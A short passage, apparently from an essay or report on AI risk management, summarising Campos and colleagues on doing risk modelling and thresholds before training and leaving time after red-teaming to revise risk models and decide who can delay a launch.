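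Campos and colleagues point out that a company can do most of the work before it trains the model, including building the risk models and setting the risk tolerance and thresholds. Measuring the model and open-ended red-teaming have to wait until there is something to test, so new hazards will tend to turn up late, when a delay is most expensive. A company that follows this plan should leave time between the red-teaming and the launch to revise its risk models, and decide beforehand who can postpone the launch if the revision takes longer.
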